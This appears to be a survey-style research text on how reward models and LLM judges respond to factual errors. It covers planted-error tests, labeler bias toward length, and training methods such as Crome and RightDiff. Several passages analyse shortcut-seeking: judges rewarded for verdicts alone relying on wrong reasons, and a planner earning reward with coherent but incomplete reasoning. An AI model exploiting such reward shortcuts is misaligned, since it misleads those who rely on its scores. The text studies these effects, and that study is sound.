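Two experiments on training labels show that accuracy and gap size are only loosely connected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the labels on a random share of preference pairs and trained scalar models on the result. With 10% of the labels swapped, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, while the average gap shrank steadily as the share of swapped labels grew. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains on graded preferences, which record how much better one answer is than the other. When an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked a pair wrongly, the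 gap averaged 3.8 points and was sometimes as large as 20. With graded preferences, the average was 0.5 and no gap exceeded 2.5. Some of that reduction may come from a narrower spread of scores overall, but graded labels do contain information about the size of the difference that a plain ranking lacks.

### GO FIGURE: counting errors in summaries

The error-count test predates current reward models. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) applied it to ten automatic metrics that score a summary against its source. The paper set five conditions for a metric of factual accuracy, one of which was that its score should track the number of errors.

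They took 500 human-written summaries from each of three collections: one-sentence BBC summaries (XSum), longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and summaries of chat conversations. A program then planted up to one, two or three errors in each summary. Entity errors swap one name or pronoun for another, and the other errors negate a verb or replace an adjective with its opposite.

Three of the metrics show the range of results on XSum. FEQA turns the summary into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers. BERTScore compares word meanings using a language model's representations, and ROUGE-1 counts shared words. The last column gives the score of an unrelated summary.

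| Metric and kind of error | Unedited | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA, entity errors | 27.87 | 23.20 | 20.05 | 15.81 | 1.18 |
| FEQA, other errors | 27.87 | 26.94 | 26.55 | 26.06 | 1.18 |
| BERTScore, entity errors | 83.76 | 83.53 | 83.36 | 83.21 | 80.08 |
| ROUGE-1, entity errors | 10.61 | 10.49 | 10.40 | 10.33 | 5.44 |
| ROUGE-1, other errors | 10.61 | 10.76 | 10.86 | 10.92 | 5.44 |

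ROUGE-1 and a variant called ROUGE-L both rise as the program adds negations and opposites, probably because "did not buy" shares more words with a long article than "bought" does. Gabriel and colleagues rightly call such metrics invalid for measuring factual accuracy.

Their main statistic, the correlation between error level and average score, is less informative about the metrics that passed. It is −1.00 for both FEQA and BERTScore on entity errors, but FEQA's score falls by 45% of the gap between its scores for an unedited summary and an unrelated one, while BERTScore's falls by 15%. Each correlation is also calculated from only three averages. In the CNN and Daily Mail collection, ROUGE-1 has a correlation of +0.96 with the number of non-entity errors because its average rose from 14.37 to 14.38 and stayed there.

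The levels overstate the number of errors, since a one-sentence summary may contain only one name that the program can swap. On XSum, summaries have an average of 0.59 entity errors at level 1, 1.14 at level 2 and 1.61 at level 3. BERTScore's drops seem to shrink with each level, from 0.23 to 0.17 to 0.15 points, but per error actually added they are 0.39, 0.31 and 0.32. After the first level, then, the drop is close to proportional to the number of errors added.

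Gabriel and colleagues also had people mark the natural errors in 250 model-written summaries from XSum and 250 from the chat collection. On XSum, the correlation between errors and score was −0.17 for BERTScore and +0.04 for FEQA. A weaker correlation is expected for individual summaries, because noise doesn't average out as it does over 500. But FEQA's correlation had the wrong sign, even though its scores had shown some of the largest and steadiest drops when entity errors were planted.

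### Error-count tests since 2025

A non-exhaustive search of recent papers found no test of scalar reward models that varied the number of errors. The needle test by Huang and colleagues appears to plant only one error per pair. It is therefore an open question whether a scalar model's score keeps falling after the first error, even for the models that do best on RM-Bench.

The main evidence on language-model judges comes from Gharsallah and colleagues, who compared five versions of each answer. Their program finds the facts in a correct answer, ranks them by importance and divides them into four groups of roughly equal weight. A language model then falsifies one more group in each successive version, and about a fifth of the facts are still true in the last one.

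They report two correlations between level and score. Pearson's measures how close the scores come to a straight line, and Kendall's uses only their order. To show what the numbers mean, the last two rows give the values for invented graders that only ever use two marks:

| Grader | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B (judge) | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (judge) | −0.63 | −0.72 |
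| Gemma 3 4B (judge) | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B (judge) | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Phi-4 14B (judge) | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (judge) | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini (checks claims) | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Invented: passes only the correct version | −0.71 | −0.63 |
| Invented: passes the correct version and level 1 | −0.87 | −0.77 |

RAGAS, the best method in the comparison, has the same Pearson correlation as a grader whose score falls only once, passing the two best versions and failing the rest. We therefore can't conclude from the Pearson correlations that scores fall in equal steps. Kendall's correlation is more useful here because, with the usual correction for ties, a grader that gives only two marks can't get a correlation stronger than −0.77 on five levels of corruption. RAGAS, Llama, Phi-4 and Gemma all had stronger correlations, so they must have distinguished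 more than two levels. The other three judges may have done so too, but with more noise.

The average scores are better evidence of proportionality. RAGAS fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, in line with the share of facts left intact, as we would expect of a method that counts correct claims. Prometheus 2 had a much flatter curve and often scored correct answers too low and wrong ones too high.

But perhaps a good judge's scores shouldn't fall steadily on these answers. One question asks from whom the United States won its independence. Level 1 changes July 4, 1776, to August 5, 1776, and level 2 changes the year to 1781. The date was already wrong, so the second change arguably does less harm than the first. The answer to the question itself becomes wrong only at level 4, when "British rule" becomes "Spanish rule". A judge that gave the most weight to answering the question correctly would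 deduct little before level 4 and a lot there.

The test also has no control edits, as Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge. To check the corruptions, they asked two people to compare the program's versions with an expert's for 20 questions. Most comparisons were ties, but the two evaluators agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.11).

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports a less direct test. Language models checked claims against documents that researchers had altered to varying degrees, and DeepSeek R1 graded the models' explanations. The grades fell from 19 out of 25 with sound English evidence to 7.85 with the most heavily altered Romanian evidence. Within each language, grades were lower when the evidence was more heavily altered, but they often fell by less than the models' accuracy did. The researchers didn't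 edit the explanations, so the number of errors in each one is unknown.

An error-count test for scalar reward models would be easy to run. Including or omitting each of three separate errors in one answer gives eight versions, one of them error-free. Scoring all eight would show how much each error lowers the score alone and whether errors together lower it by the sum of their separate effects. It would also avoid a problem with always adding errors in the same order. If the worst error comes first, the later drops are smaller even when the model penalizes each error correctly. Matching versions with one, two and three harmless edits would serve as controls.

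### Do models and people agree on which errors are worse?

In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the kind of error but kept the number at one. They wrote Chinese descriptions of photographs and changed one character in each to give the wrong age or sex for the person, or the wrong color or type for a piece of clothing. Twenty-five university students rated the results from 0 to 100, seeing the photograph half the time and a correct description the other half. Eight photographs, four kinds of error and these two conditions made 64 items.

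GPT-4o and Doubao, a model from ByteDance, rated the same items. Two text-only models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek R1, rated the half that came with a correct description. These are the average ratings implied by the published statistical model, where a lower rating means a worse error:

| Error | Example | People, text | GPT-4o, text | Doubao, text | People, photo | GPT-4o, photo | Doubao, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
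| Sex | man → woman | 26 | 70 | 44 | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Color | yellow → purple | 38 | 79 | 62 | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | man → boy | 51 | 78 | 66 | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Clothing type | top → coat | 59 | 87 | 70 | 53 | 59 | 35 |

Both people and models rated getting the person's sex wrong as the worst error. Averaged over both conditions, people rated color errors 16 points lower than age errors, while GPT-4o rated them 2 points higher and both DeepSeek models rated them slightly higher. Doubao's ranking was closest to the human one, but most of the differences between its ratings were small.

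GPT-4o also gave ratings 28 to 34 points higher, depending on the error, when it had a correct description to compare with instead of the photograph. People's ratings hardly changed for errors in age and sex and rose by about 6 points for errors in color and clothing type. Only one character differed between the two descriptions, and GPT-4o may have based its rating largely on how similar the sentences were.

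Such disagreements can occur even when the overall correlation is high. On the text items, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.78 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3, even though both misplaced color. Penalty sizes can differ even more. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two essay graders whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

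Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that the human brain processes color separately and that language models lack this grounding, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation. The human order is also not settled, since an earlier study of image descriptions, from 2020, found color errors worse than errors about sex, and age errors the mildest. Sun, Chen and colleagues used only eight photographs, and their participants were all students. No one rated an error-free description, so the ratings show which errors people consider worse but not how many points each error took off.

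In *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), three experts and a pool of language-model judges rated the severity of natural errors in answers to factual questions, from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). The experts rated 519 of the answers. Each expert's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the judges', similar to the figures for image descriptions. But the judges bunched their ratings at the severe end of the scale. They also overrated moderate errors, and 33.5% of their ratings of 2.0 were too severe, compared with 13.7% of the experts'. The study has a single author and several of its preregistered checks failed, so these figures need confirmation.

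Planting errors at several levels of severity would allow a more controlled test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does this with scientific papers, using subtle, clear and blatant versions of four kinds of error. Each corrupted copy has only four errors, because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. However, the levels can be compared only within the same kind of error. A "clear" mistake in a citation may be much harder to find than a "clear" mistake in an equation, and the labels don't measure how much harm a mistake would do.

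### When equal steps are the wrong target

One invalid step makes a proof invalid, so a second doesn't change whether it should be accepted. A score that measures only whether to accept the proof should therefore drop at the first error and then stay flat, which is roughly what happens when a solution is scored by its weakest step. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices of strict mathematicians should learn the same pattern. The flat curve in the table above is a defect only if people care whether an answer has one error or three.

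Training can call for a different curve, one where the score keeps falling as errors are added. Early on, every attempt at a hard proof may contain errors. If they all get the same low score, the model can't learn that one mistake is better than five. A graded score rewards attempts with fewer errors, which helps the model improve if those attempts really are closer to a valid proof.

Judges seem to give too much partial credit in some cases. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares judges' marks for students' solutions with experts' marks. In two of its examples, the judge named the student's key error but still gave too many points, so more practice at finding errors would not fix the problem.

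In medical advice, useful facts can outweigh a harmful error in the score. Suppose an answer earns one point for each of ten useful facts and loses two for recommending a lethal dose. It scores 8, while a safe answer with seven useful facts scores 7. A penalty of more than three points would reverse that order, and a penalty of more than ten would put the dangerous answer below zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, subtracts a set penalty for each error and lets the total go negative, on the grounds that some answers are worse than useless.

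Counting claims has the same weakness if every claim has equal weight. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports that scores from such metrics hardly change when the key fact in an answer is wrong or missing. In the independence example, such a metric would penalize "Spanish rule" no more than a wrong detail about the holiday.

A score should sometimes rise when an error is added. If a student drops a minus sign in one line and another later, the two mistakes can cancel and leave the final answer correct. A process reward model that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer should then raise its score after the second mistake. But a score has no good reason to rise when the errors don't interact. Of the three measures, how often scores rise is therefore the safest to compare across subjects, while how steeply they should fall depends on how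 much the errors would harm someone who relied on the answer.

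## Why reward models miss errors, and training them on planted ones

Reward models learn from labels, which people or other models produce by choosing between two answers. If these labelers overlook a false statement, the reward model gets little training to penalize it. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) planted errors in answers to test whether labelers notice them.

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in twelve ways each. Of the six versions with about 100 words, one was correct, three contained factual errors, and two contained spelling or grammar mistakes. The other six had the same mix but only about 50 words. They checked every answer by hand because GPT-4 sometimes left out the requested errors. Crowd workers in the United States then compared every pair of versions in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons in all. Twenty "experts", who had master's degrees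 but no special knowledge of the topics, made 200 of the same comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also acted as judges.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Every version starts at 1000:

| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
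| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Elo uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one point of reward. A scalar reward model that reproduced the crowd workers' ratings exactly would subtract 0.10 points for one minor error, 0.38 for three major errors, and 0.70 for halving the length of a correct answer. The ratings also imply that crowd workers would choose the long answer with three major errors over the short correct one 58% of the time.

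The crowd workers' 17-point penalty for one minor error could be chance, since each of their ratings has a standard error of roughly 10 points. The experts' ratings are much noisier, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. But the experts rated correct answers 270 points above answers with major errors, and that gap is too large to be noise.

Some of the minor errors are debatable. For example, those in one answer about coping with stress include advice to sleep for ten hours and a made-up meditation teacher, which a reader could reasonably let pass. The major errors for the same question include drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", a mixture of flute playing and yoga. Readers don't need to look these up to see that they are wrong, so the crowd workers' small penalty for major errors probably came more from careless reading than from a lack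 of knowledge.

GPT-4 penalized major errors heavily but still rated the long answer with three minor errors above the short correct one. The instructions asked it to consider the level of detail, so this preference isn't simply a mistake. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about accuracy alone, the order reversed. The short correct answer scored 1158, and the long one with minor errors scored 993. Asking crowd workers about accuracy alone didn't help much, since they rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955.

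These results describe the labelers of 2023, but developers still train reward models on preference data from that period. One widely used set, UltraFeedback, may have better labels than most because GPT-4 rated truthfulness separately from other qualities. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers were 13% longer in UltraFeedback, 20% longer in visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena and 36% longer in GPT-4's overall verdicts for AlpacaEval. Longer answers are sometimes better, so these percentages don't measure bias directly.

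### Training pairs that differ in many ways

Even a carefully assigned label records only which answer was preferred. If the more accurate answer in a pair is also longer and better formatted, the training loss falls whether the reward model learns to reward accuracy, length or formatting. Length and formatting are much easier to detect than accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn a preference from a small number of pairs with a single difference. They removed every pair containing lists from a training set and added pairs in which the answers were identical except that the preferred one used a list. These made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs. The reward model's preference for answers with lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs that differed only in bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

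Pairs of clean and corrupted answers isolate a difference in the same way, so they could teach a reward model to penalize errors just as efficiently. But any model can detect a list from the text alone, whereas to detect a wrong date it must have learned the right one or be able to work it out. Training on five hundred pairs might teach a reward model to penalize wrong dates, but it wouldn't provide the dates of events not included in those pairs.

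### Missing knowledge and unwritten reasoning

The best evidence that judges lack knowledge is how much they improve when given a reference answer, as GPT-4-Turbo did on FBI and four newer judges did on long analyses. But missing knowledge can't explain every failure, because the judges in the CoT-Pass@k audit overlooked wrong numbers in sums they could easily have done.

Scalar models have a further handicap because they must check answers without writing anything down. The reasoning part of Long-form RewardBench gives some idea of how much this matters. It pairs correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, averaging about 6,000 tokens, and the errors are natural rather than planted. Of the 16 scalar models Huang and colleagues list, 15 scored between 65% and 73%. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 90.2%.

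Huang and colleagues credit the judge's written reasoning and conclude that scalar models can't get much beyond 70%, but their own results are less clear-cut. A Skywork V2 scalar model with only three billion parameters reached 78.7%, while the other five judges scored between 70% and 80%. The judges also saw both solutions together. When Gemini graded each solution separately, as scalar models do, its accuracy fell to 64.9%, partly because ties counted as failures. A fairer test would compare the same model with and without written reasoning, grading one solution at a time on a fine scale.

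### Crome: changing one quality at a time

If reward models overlook errors because their training pairs differ in too many ways, training them on pairs with fewer differences should help. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) with Crome, a method that adds edited answers to the UltraFeedback dataset.

For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse in one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a training pair, with the better one marked as preferred. Many of these edits are broader than a planted error, since making an answer less relevant may change several sentences.

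Crome also adds pairs of answers that should get the same score. It takes two answers, which may be originals or rewrites, and attaches an unrelated question. For example, two answers about the French Revolution are equally useless to someone who asked how to bake bread. Finally, Srivastava and colleagues discard the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the preference pairs use the usual loss, −log σ(Δ), and the tied pairs use

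tie loss = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The tie loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 when the scores differ by one point and to 1.55 when they differ by three, whichever answer scores higher.

Srivastava and colleagues trained scalar models from three base models, with and without the new pairs, and tested them on the original RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The last four columns give the change in percentage points for each part of the benchmark:

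| Base model | Ordinary training | With Crome | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 85.5% | −1.0 | +7.0 | +14.8 | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 80.8% | −0.3 | +12.4 | +10.9 | +9.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 72.5% | −1.5 | +15.4 | +9.8 | +4.1 |

The gains are large, but much of them is in safety, which has little to do with small errors. RRM, an earlier method of adding training pairs, achieved some of the same improvement. Crome beat RRM by 2.0 to 5.5 points on average, but RRM did better on hard chat questions for two of the three base models.

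The starting score was also low. Version 0.2 of the 2024 Skywork model, trained on other data, scores 93.1% on the same benchmark in a comparison by Huang and colleagues. Edited pairs may improve a model less when its training set is already good.

Part of Crome's benefit probably comes from Gemini's knowledge. The method still worked when the open model Gemma 3 27B did the editing instead, but a side-by-side version of the 9-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points, compared with 6.6 with Gemini.

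The tied pairs also matter. Srivastava and colleagues trained a version with only the better and worse rewrites, and it did worse than every version that also had tied pairs. The gap was especially clear on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model still ranks answers correctly after harmless changes to prompts and answers, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. Training on edited answers seems to need pairs that teach the reward model which changes to ignore, just as a planted-error test needs control edits.

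### Seven kinds of flawed reasoning

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, planted errors more systematically to train a reward model that scores reasoning. They took 3,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 3,000 programming problems, each with a reference solution. They removed the final answers and finished code from the solutions so that only the reasoning remained. A language model then wrote flawed versions of each, using seven kinds of flaw per subject:

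| Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Wrong algorithm |
| Wrong operation | Missing edge case |
| Omitted case or condition | Index off by one |
| Mixed-up units | False assumption about the program's state |
| Unsupported jump | Plan too slow for the input |
| Stopping at an intermediate value | Vague description in place of a usable plan |
| Wordy filler | Irrelevant explanation |

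For mathematics, the instructions told the language model to carry the error through the later calculations, so a reward model usually can't find it just by looking for a contradiction. The instructions also prohibited any comment on the error, which should remove one of the traces found in earlier planted errors.

A language-model judge then rated every version for five qualities, such as whether the steps fit together and whether the calculations are correct, and gave it an overall rating. The reward model learns to predict all six ratings, and its final score s is a number between 0 and 1. The training loss is

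loss = quality loss + 0.5 × overall loss + 0.7 × ranking loss

where the ranking loss is −log σ(s_reference − s_flawed). In each update, the model scores one reference solution and four flawed versions of it. Because no score can lead another by more than 1, the ranking loss never falls below 0.31 and keeps pushing the scores apart even when their order is right. The judge's ratings counteract this by giving the model a target for how bad each flaw is.

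On 299 mathematics problems kept out of training, the reward model scored the reference above the flawed version in 99.15% of 1,887 pairs. It was least accurate on arithmetic slips, at 97.8%. The reward model writes no reasoning, so if these results reflect actual checking, a model can check short school problems without writing anything down. Such problems are much easier to check than a competition solution of 6,000 tokens.

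### Checking by running the program

Han and colleagues built the reward model to help train a planner, a language model that writes only the reasoning for a problem. A second model, the executor, stays unchanged and writes a program from that reasoning. Automatic tests then check whether the program works. Testing the program is a direct alternative to judging the reasoning, because a flaw that breaks the program lowers the reward even if no reward model notices it. But a planner can get full credit for poor reasoning if the executor writes a correct program anyway.

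To combine the two approaches, they measured how much the reasoning helped. The executor tried each problem three times with the reasoning and three times without it, and the difference between the two success rates is the uplift u. The planner's reward was

0.5 × test result + 0.5 × reward model score × u

These are the average success rates on four sets of programming problems, with planners trained from Qwen2.5 7B:

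| Reward used to train the planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Tests only | 52.3% |
| Tests and reward model score, without uplift | 51.6% |
| Tests and untrained judge's score × uplift | 51.6% |
| Tests and reward model score × uplift | 54.9% |

Training with tests alone raised the success rate by 1.8 points, and the full reward added another 2.6. For mathematics, where the automatic check compares the final answer with the known answer, training with the check alone raised the success rate from 46.5% to 64.7%, and training with the full reward raised it to 69.2%.

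Adding the reward model's score without the uplift gave a slightly lower success rate than tests alone. Han and colleagues suggest that the planner could earn a high score with coherent reasoning that left out a detail the executor needed. The reward model's score did help when combined with the uplift. The untrained judge used the same grading rubric but gave full marks to 573 of 600 pieces of the planner's reasoning, so its scores barely varied. Replacing this judge with the trained reward model raised the success rate by 3.3 points.

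Some of these differences may be due to chance. Measuring the uplift with five attempts should be more accurate than with three, yet the success rate fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. The formula also behaves oddly when reasoning makes the executor less successful. Because u is then negative, reasoning that the reward model rates highly loses more reward than reasoning it rates poorly.

Running tests works only where someone has written them. For factual answers, the closest equivalent is checking each claim against a reference. Gharsallah and colleagues found that this tracked corruption better than an overall grade did.

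### RightDiff: rewarding a judge for its reasons

Chen and colleagues left the answers unedited and trained a judge, RightDiff, to handle pairs that differ in many ways. The judge has to identify the differences that matter and base its verdict on them. They collected about 109,000 preference pairs from four public sources. One source pairs working programs with copies that contain a planted bug, and another contrasts correct and incorrect steps in mathematical solutions. The other two contain more general preference data, so planted errors are only part of the training.

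The judge works in four stages. It lists the differences between the two answers and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion, and then picks a winner. A wrong fact is material, for instance, while extra length usually isn't. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, produced the training examples by carrying out the stages separately. It wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the answers, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify a choice it had already made. Chen and colleagues kept only the examples in which the larger model's verdict matched the original label.

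After learning from 50,000 of these examples, the judge went through reinforcement learning on 5,000 difficult pairs. The reward depends on both its verdict and its reasons:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (sum of match scores / K)

K is the number of points on the larger model's list of reasons for that pair. Another language model compares the judge's claims with the list and scores each match from 0 to 1. If the list has three points and the judge makes five claims, only the first three claims count. If one of those fully matches a point, another half matches a different point and the third matches nothing, the reward is 1.5/3 = 0.5 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Limiting the number of claims stops the judge from earning reward by listing everything it can think of. Each claim can match only one point, so the judge can't get credit for several points with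 one vague remark.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens without parts of this reward. The last column is the share of verdicts that were right but not supported by the reasons on the list:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
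| Verdict and reasons added, not multiplied | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
| No limit on the number of claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% |
| Claims can match several points | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% |
| Full reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often more polished. The share of right verdicts with the wrong reasons almost doubled. This is good evidence that training on verdicts alone can make a judge rely more on shortcuts. The judge trained with the full reward scored 4.3 points higher on RM-Bench than the verdict-only version and 2.6 points higher than the judge trained only on examples.

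The improvement in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the reward trains the judge to match the same kind of list that the measure uses. A larger language model wrote those lists, so a judge could lose credit for giving a valid reason that the larger model missed. The gains on RM-Bench don't have this problem, because its labels don't depend on the lists.

### Traces of editing, unseen flaws and natural errors

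A reward model trained on planted errors may learn to recognize the editing instead of the errors. This is a serious concern for the 99% accuracy that Han and colleagues report. In the mathematics set, the reference solutions come from GSM8K, while a language model wrote every flawed version, so a reward model could separate the two by small patterns in the language model's wording. It could also identify one kind of flaw by length, since the solutions with wordy filler average 235 words and the references about 50.

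The sizes of the score gaps don't show whether the reward model was responding to the errors themselves or to signs of editing. It scored references 0.52 points higher than solutions with arithmetic slips and 0.73 points higher than solutions with a wrong operation. A model responding to the errors might well penalize the wrong operation more. But an arithmetic slip probably also changes less of the text, so a model responding to signs of editing could produce the same pattern.

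Crome has better protection against this problem. Its rewrites are sometimes better and sometimes worse than the originals, so signs of editing don't reveal which answer should win. The tied pairs also help because they include rewritten answers under unrelated questions, and a reward model that always scored edited text lower would do badly on them. RightDiff's training data has a simpler safeguard, the removal of comments that would reveal a planted bug.

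There is little evidence about whether these gains extend to errors unlike those in training. Han and colleagues' validation set contains the same seven kinds of flaw as their training set. Crome improved results on a benchmark that its editing model didn't create, but the paper doesn't report how well it handles kinds of error missing from its edits.

Crome provides some evidence on natural errors. Srivastava and colleagues had reward models choose among several attempts by Gemma 2 9B at GSM8K problems, where the mistakes were the language model's own. The Crome model consistently chose better than the ordinary one, whatever the number of attempts. The planner experiment also tests natural errors, though indirectly, and there the reward model's score helped only in combination with the uplift.

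RightDiff's results on code are less encouraging. Its training data includes planted bugs, but code is its weakest subject on RM-Bench, where the code errors are natural. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 3.4 points lower on that subject than RubricARROW, a judge of the same size. The planted bugs may still have helped, but Chen and colleagues didn't train a version without them to compare.

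In the earlier self-correction experiment, small models recognized fewer natural errors than planted ones, even when the two were almost identical. A reward model trained on planted errors could also have trouble recognizing natural ones if the planted errors appear in places where language models rarely make mistakes.

Han and colleagues' data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train the reward model on six of the seven kinds of flaw and test it on the seventh, then on natural errors in solutions to the same problems. They should also have the language model that planted the flaws make harmless edits to the reference solutions, because a reward model that had learned only to recognize editing would score those edited solutions lower too.
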